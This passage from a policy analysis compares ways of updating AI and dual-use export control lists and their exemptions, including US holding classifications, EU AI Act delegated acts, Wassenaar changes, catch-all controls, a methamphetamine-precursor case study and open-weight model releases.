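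Companies can't use the normal appeals process against a 0Y521 classification. The bureau reasons that the decision rests on military advantage or foreign policy, not on the item's technical characteristics. This is only partly convincing, because an appeals official is badly placed to second-guess the Pentagon about military advantage but could easily check a company's claim that foreign rivals already sell the same thing. Anyone may still ask the bureau to amend the rule. Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs* asks whether anybody has ever made such a request and whether the bureau has ever granted one.

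The time limit makes the lack of an appeal easier to accept, since a mistaken control eventually expires. The bureau had proposed a maximum of three years, which some commenters thought was too long. It removed the maximum because it concluded that international negotiations might occasionally take longer than that.

### Three years of control on map-reading software

The bureau used the series for AI on 6 January 2020. Its rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), created entry 0D521 for software that trains a neural network to find objects in map imagery, such as satellite photographs. An analyst could mark some vehicles in a few pictures, and the software would learn to find similar ones in thousands of others. The entry covered only software specially designed for this work that did all of the following:

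- let the user pick out examples of an object, and of things that are not that object, through a graphical interface
- adjusted the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation
- trained a particular kind of neural network on them
- used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns

An exporter could escape the control by leaving out any one of these features. A program that learned from a file of coordinates, with no graphical interface, would not have been controlled. But Akin Gump's lawyers found the individual terms vague. The bureau had not defined "geospatial", which might cover only pictures from satellites and aircraft, or also data from the sensors on a car and even a panoramic phone video with location data. They also wondered whether most image-recognition programs match rotational patterns.

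The lawyers called it the first dual-use export control to explicitly cover a kind of AI software. It applied from the day of publication, so companies had to work out immediately whether they were breaking it. A foreign programmer working in the United States might have needed a licence to see the source code, even if they had written it. This made the law less certain. The bureau reduced the uncertainty slightly by taking comments for two months after the control began, although the procedure did not require it to.

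Squire Patton Boggs (2020), another law firm, told clients that the first twelve months would give the government time to find a suitable longer-term control. The government sent its proposal to Wassenaar within the year, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) extended the control because the pandemic had kept the member states from meeting. A year later the bureau extended it again, to 6 January 2023, explaining in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) that the states had not discussed the proposal enough in 2021.

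The bureau's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023) names 14 entries that it revised as a result of the Wassenaar states' December 2022 meeting, and none of them covers this software. The current table of holding classifications, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still gives 6 January 2023 as the date when the 0D521 software becomes EAR99, as does the copy on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website. The table was last amended in January 2022. Entries can evidently stay in the table after they expire, because it also includes an epoxy for hiding components from X-rays, with an expiry date in November 2016.

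The control therefore seems to have lapsed after three years. That may have been right, because by 2023 programmers could download good object-detection software for free, and a licence requirement that only American companies faced would have done little to stop a foreign army from getting it. But the software may also have become more useful to armies since 2020. The rule required the bureau to publish its reasons for extending the control but not for letting it end, so the software returned to the residual category without any public finding that it was safe. Publishing a one-page explanation whenever a holding classification ends would solve this with almost no effort.

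### Changing the EU's lists without a new law

The European Commission can change some parts of the EU's AI Act by delegated act, a measure that amends the details of a law within limits the law sets. In this way, it can add uses to the high-risk list or remove them. It can also change the conditions that exempt an AI system from the high-risk tier, such as the condition that the system performs only a narrow procedural task.

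A new use can be added only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* lists eleven factors that the Commission must consider, including how many people use the system, how autonomously it acts, whether the people it affects can opt out, whether the harm is reversible and how large the benefits are. Past harm and "significant concerns" in documented reports to the authorities both count. The Commission could therefore act on a documented warning before anyone is harmed, although in its first review it set aside incidents that had harmed nobody.

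The test for removing a use is different. The use must no longer pose any significant risk, and removing it must not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. Suppose officials score risk from 0 to 10, regard anything above 3 as significant, and give the listed uses scores between 5 and 9. A new use that scores 4 can't join the list, because it is less risky than every use already on it. But if a listed use falls from 6 to 4, it has to stay, because 4 is still significant. Two equally risky uses would then get different treatment because one used to be more dangerous.

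Having different thresholds for adding a use to the list and removing it keeps the use from moving on and off whenever a new study shifts its score a little, which would be expensive for companies. A thermostat similarly switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one so that the boiler doesn't keep starting and stopping. Companies also notice needless duties sooner than the public notices a mistaken exemption, which is a reason to be slower to remove protection than to restore it.

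The European Commission's powers over the escape conditions also differ, as its *Article 6* shows. The Commission may add or modify a condition if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that some systems in the sensitive areas pose no significant risk, but it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. No amendment may lower the overall level of protection.

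This last requirement presumably refers to protection against significant risks, so it allows exemptions for harmless systems. Read strictly, it would rule out every new exemption, because each one frees somebody from a duty. A business could reasonably object that the Act makes tightening the rules compulsory but loosening them optional. The July 2026 amendments partly address that objection by requiring the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where makers of regulated products can skip requirements of the AI Act because other product laws already give equal protection. The Commission has no deadline for adding a use to the high-risk list.

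A delegated act can be fairly quick. Under *Chapter XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The change takes effect unless one of them objects within three months, or within six if either asks for more time.

Inaction by the Commission therefore preserves the old list, but once the Commission has adopted a change, inaction by the legislators lets it through. The Commission's stage has been the slow one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for the first review of the lists. It adopted the report in May 2026, about nine months late, a delay longer than the maximum time the legislators have to block a change. The Commission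 also can't use Article 7 yet, if artificialintelligenceact.eu is right that the article applies only from 2 December 2027. This does little harm by itself, because the duties for listed uses start on the same day.

### New laws and unanimous states

The Commission can't add a ninth sensitive area, such as companionship, or ban another practice without a new law. Legislators don't have to meet any standard of evidence and can go beyond what the Commission proposed. They did so with the ban on nudification tools, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces to the Council's negotiating position of March 2026.

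The amending law took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force. But reopening a law to close one gap also lets other people seek changes to the rest of it. The law that banned nudification tools also postponed the duties for the eight sensitive areas by sixteen months. The legislators had practical reasons for the delay, since the technical standards and some of the national authorities were not ready.

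The 42 Wassenaar states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a change. Russia is one of them, and the others can't easily remove it. An analysis summarised by WorldECR (2024) pointed out that Russia wants to keep its veto and would not vote for its own removal. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter by the Swedish research institute SIPRI, reports that Russia used that veto in 2025 to stop several additions to the lists. The EU and a growing number of countries then adopted their own controls on those items.

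The states can still agree on less contentious changes. In their *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they announced updates to the entries for lasers and cameras and removed controls on certain temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems, which they now consider to have no military significance.

They also raised some limits in 2022, this time with a fairly good explanation. The limit for software and technology for fast computers rose from 15 to 24 weighted teraflops, a measure of computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected a single processor to reach 2 weighted teraflops within a year, and manufacturers could link eight of them without special knowledge, for a total of 16. By about 2025 it expected 2.5 per processor, or 20 for a group of eight, which would still be under the new limit. This explains why the old limit had become hard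 to enforce, but like the justifications that GAO criticised twenty years earlier, it includes little about military uses.

The states also raised the limit for certain green lasers from 50 watts to 80, partly because Chinese companies already sold lasers in that range. Arguments about foreign competition usually come from manufacturers, who benefit if officials accept them. The arguments may still be true, and anyone can check them against a competitor's catalogue. If officials relied on the manufacturers' word instead, as they did with the fast servers in 2002, the industry could more easily steer their decisions in its own interest.

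After states agree on a change at Wassenaar, each has to change its own rules. The United States applied most of the December 2022 decisions ten months later, in October 2023. The European Commission updated the EU's list in September 2026 to match decisions from 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). An exporter in one Wassenaar state can therefore sell an item without a licence for months after a competitor in another state starts to need one.

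### Acting first and getting approval later

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow smaller ones under supervision. It would also have a list of exemptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The exemptions are probably sound for the hazard the drafters had in mind, an AI that people can't control. They would be a poor guide to other hazards, because "medical technology" could include a program that designs molecules.

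The drafters expected the treaty's limits and definitions to go out of date. Urgent changes could take effect immediately, but would lapse after thirty days unless approved. This is a holding classification that expires much sooner. It lets officials act the day they learn of a danger, and stops a control from staying in place just because nobody has got round to ending it.

A thirty-day limit on temporary controls may be too short, though. Its main effect is to force a decision by the thirtieth day, when an independent test may not have finished. A shorter limit reduces the damage from a mistake, but it doesn't justify acting on weaker evidence. With the invented figures used earlier, a temporary control was worthwhile only if the danger was more than 40% likely to be real, whether the control lasted a month or a year. The drafters could keep the thirty days and allow one extension for a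 test already under way.

Companies would object that an urgent change could make a training run illegal halfway through. Export officials often handle a similar problem by letting shipments already on their way continue. When the American bureau tightened some entries in October 2023, it gave exporters two months to complete such shipments. A similar grace period would be reasonable for a training run if the developer kept the resulting model secured until officials decided. A grace period for publication would defeat the purpose of the change, because a developer could upload the model before the period ended.

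| Route | Who decides | Time to take effect | Evidence required | Challenge | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US holding classification | Commerce, with Defense and State | Immediate on publication | Significant military or intelligence advantage, or a foreign-policy reason | No appeal, but anyone can request an amendment | The item becomes EAR99 after a year |
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Usually three to six months after adoption | Tests in the Act, which differ for adding and removing | EU courts, for those with standing | The old list stays, but an adopted act takes effect |
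| EU legislation | Parliament and the Council | Eight months to more than three years | None fixed | EU courts, in limited cases | The old law stays |
| Wassenaar change | All 42 states, then each government | Yearly meetings, then often nine or ten months | Whatever persuades every state | Depends on national law | The old list stays |
| Urgent change in the draft treaty | The treaty's officials, subject to later approval | Immediate | A judgement that the change is urgent | The approval vote | The change lapses after thirty days |

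Both immediate routes are temporary, which seems right for AI because officials who act quickly will often be wrong. But a temporary control may run out before a permanent one is ready. A permanent replacement for 0D521 depended on a body that needed unanimity and was working during a pandemic. A holding classification for AI should therefore lead to a procedure that one government can complete by itself, even if it also seeks agreement abroad.

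### Whether catch-all controls make exemption lists safe

Export law also has a catch-all control, which applies to unlisted items when the exporter knows, or officials say, that the buyer intends a dangerous use. A defender of exemption lists could argue that if this control works, an outdated list does little harm.

The United States adopted broad controls of this kind after President George H. W. Bush announced a new policy against weapons proliferation in December 1990. Iraq had spent the 1980s buying ordinary industrial goods for its weapons programmes, many of which were not on any list. Under rules the Commerce Department issued in 1991, exporters needed a licence for goods that otherwise needed none if they knew the goods were for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. Officials could also require a licence for a particular sale by informing the exporter.

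The EU included a catch-all for unlisted items in its first dual-use regulation in 1994. Article 4 of the current regulation, adopted in 2021, covers unlisted items for weapons of mass destruction and their missiles, for military use in countries under an arms embargo, and for use in illegally exported military goods. An exporter who is aware of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether the sale needs authorisation. This is easier on exporters than having to judge the legal consequences alone. Member states can also extend the duty to exporters who have grounds for suspicion.

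The American bureau widened another control of this type in April 2020. Under *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020), an item has a military end use if it supports any one of several activities, such as operating, repairing or overhauling military equipment. Previously, the definition of "use" required six such activities together, so an exporter could argue that a part used only for repairs did not qualify.

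A catch-all makes an exemption list safe only if, among other conditions, it covers everything the list leaves out. The 2020 rule did not, because for China it applied only to items on a supplementary list of lightly controlled products, which did not include EAR99 goods. A drafter who relied on the rule to cover the residual category would have been relying on another list, which could also go out of date.

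The catch-all must also name the hazard in question. These rules concern weapons and armies, so they can't protect an exemption in consumer law. They would do nothing about an image generator that makes fake nude images of schoolgirls or a chatbot that harms a teenager. Within their own field they are better than most lists, because they apply to any item that serves the dangerous use, including items invented after the rule was written.

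Catch-all controls also assume that the dangerous use follows an export, so they don't cover someone who misuses a program in the country where they bought it. The Spiez exercise, for example, took place on the company's own server. American export rules also exclude most software that anyone can download, so a catch-all rarely applies to a published model, regardless of what its publisher knows.

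The most doubtful premise is that the exporter knows how the buyer will use the product. American law defines knowledge broadly, so it includes awareness of a high probability, and an exporter can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. This works fairly well for a company selling one large machine, because its salesman meets the buyer, its engineers visit the factory, and somebody notices if a supposed dairy orders a pump that resists nerve-agent ingredients. A company selling a general-purpose model can have a million customers with whom it has never discussed their plans, including some who haven't yet decided how they will use the model.

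Companies that run models as online services can see what customers ask for, so in some respects they know more than any machine-tool salesman did. A duty to refuse and report requests for weapons work would suit them well, but they would have to read private conversations, or at least have a program do so. The duty would need limits to protect privacy, just as phone companies don't listen to every call.

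The government may know about dangers that exporters don't. American officials used their power to inform an exporter when they wrote to Nvidia about its H20 chip, and the letter took effect long before anyone could have revised the public criteria. Such letters are the fastest way to close an exemption, but they are private and bind only the companies that receive them, so a competitor may be free to sell the same product until it receives its own letter. The government should therefore follow each letter with a public rule within a fixed time.

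Catch-all controls make an outdated exemption less dangerous when there are few sellers, identifiable buyers and a recognisable military use. These conditions held for centrifuge parts and still hold for large orders of chips. They mostly don't hold for software that many people use for many purposes, so the list itself has to be accurate for such software.

### What happened when the US closed an exemption for cold medicine

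Few exemptions have been closed in a way that lets researchers measure the effect. One of these covered American medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which people take for asthma and blocked noses. Illegal laboratories can turn either chemical into methamphetamine. Congress controlled bulk sales in 1988 but exempted medicines that were legally on the market. Methamphetamine producers then switched from buying powder to buying tablets.

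The government then closed the exemption in stages. In *Impacts of federal ephedrine and pseudoephedrine regulations on methamphetamine-related hospital admissions* (2003), James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu examined the original control on bulk powder (November 1989) and later controls on medicines with ephedrine as the only active ingredient (August 1995), medicines combining ephedrine with other drugs (October 1996) and pseudoephedrine products (October 1997). They used a statistical model to test whether monthly methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada changed when each control began, after allowing for trends and seasons.

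Three of the rules affected chemicals in the forms that large producers used. Admissions fell after each one, by about a third to about 70% depending on the rule and the state. The 1996 rule affected medicines used mostly by small producers and had little effect. This comparison strengthens the case that the rules caused the falls, because a general decline in drug use should not have followed the large producers' supplies so closely.

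The falls in admissions did not last. Admissions climbed back after the 1989 rule, before the 1995 rule took effect, and rose again after the 1995 fall. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the 1995 episode in *The War on Drugs* (2009) and found that the price of methamphetamine tripled but returned to its old level within four months, while hospital admissions fell by half and were close to their previous level within eighteen months. They also note that in May 1995, three months before the rule took effect, federal agents shut down two suppliers that provided more than half of the chemicals used to make the drug nationally. The raids may have caused much of the fall that coincided with the rule.

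Producers recovered partly by switching to whatever was still exempt. When ephedrine tablets became harder to get, they bought pseudoephedrine. An official who removes one exemption should review similar ones the same day. The American government took more than two years to go from controlling the first kind of tablet to controlling the last. The controls still helped, since eighteen months of fewer admissions spared many people serious harm. They also inconvenienced people with colds, who from 2006 had to show identification and sign a logbook to buy pseudoephedrine.

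### Acting after a model is public

Late action could work on methamphetamine because producers use up their ingredients. A laboratory that bought ten thousand tablets in July needs more in August, so a rule that starts in August still affects it. A model's weights don't run out, so the same rule would have no effect on weights downloaded in July, which people can keep using, copying and sharing for years.

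Regulators can have very little time to change a list. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within twelve days of announcing the model. A delegated act takes months to come into effect after it is adopted, and Wassenaar meets once a year. An American-style holding classification could have taken effect in time, but only if three departments had tested the model and agreed within those twelve days. Moonshot's location in China would have been a further obstacle.

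After a developer releases a model's weights, governments can still require hosting services to remove a dangerous model, which stops casual users but not determined ones. They can regulate the services that run it and the sale of chips to run it on, and control its successors. They can also warn the people at risk, so that a hospital, for example, can fix its software before someone uses the model to attack it. But none of these measures effectively returns the model to the controlled category. A regulator has to make the important decision before publication, when the evidence is weakest, and this is the best argument for testing strong models before their developers release the weights.

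Open models let universities, small companies and poorer countries do work they could not otherwise afford, and defenders use them too. Requiring a licence for every release would delay thousands of harmless models to stop a few dangerous ones. It would be better to require a short notice period only for models that score highly on a dangerous task. During that period, officials could impose a temporary control or let the release go ahead.

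In its draft export controls of 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed restricting 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for future open-source exports. It covers putting a restricted model on computers abroad, but not letting foreigners use it through a website or app.

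The exemption for public technology is sensible, because requiring a licence for something anyone can download would burden honest exporters without stopping anyone. But unlike most exemptions, it depends on something a company can do by itself, so a developer that expects its model to appear on the final list has a reason to publish the weights first. The ministry seems to have anticipated some of this. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Officials would then know about a planned export, but they would still have to decide whether to stop it before the upload finished.
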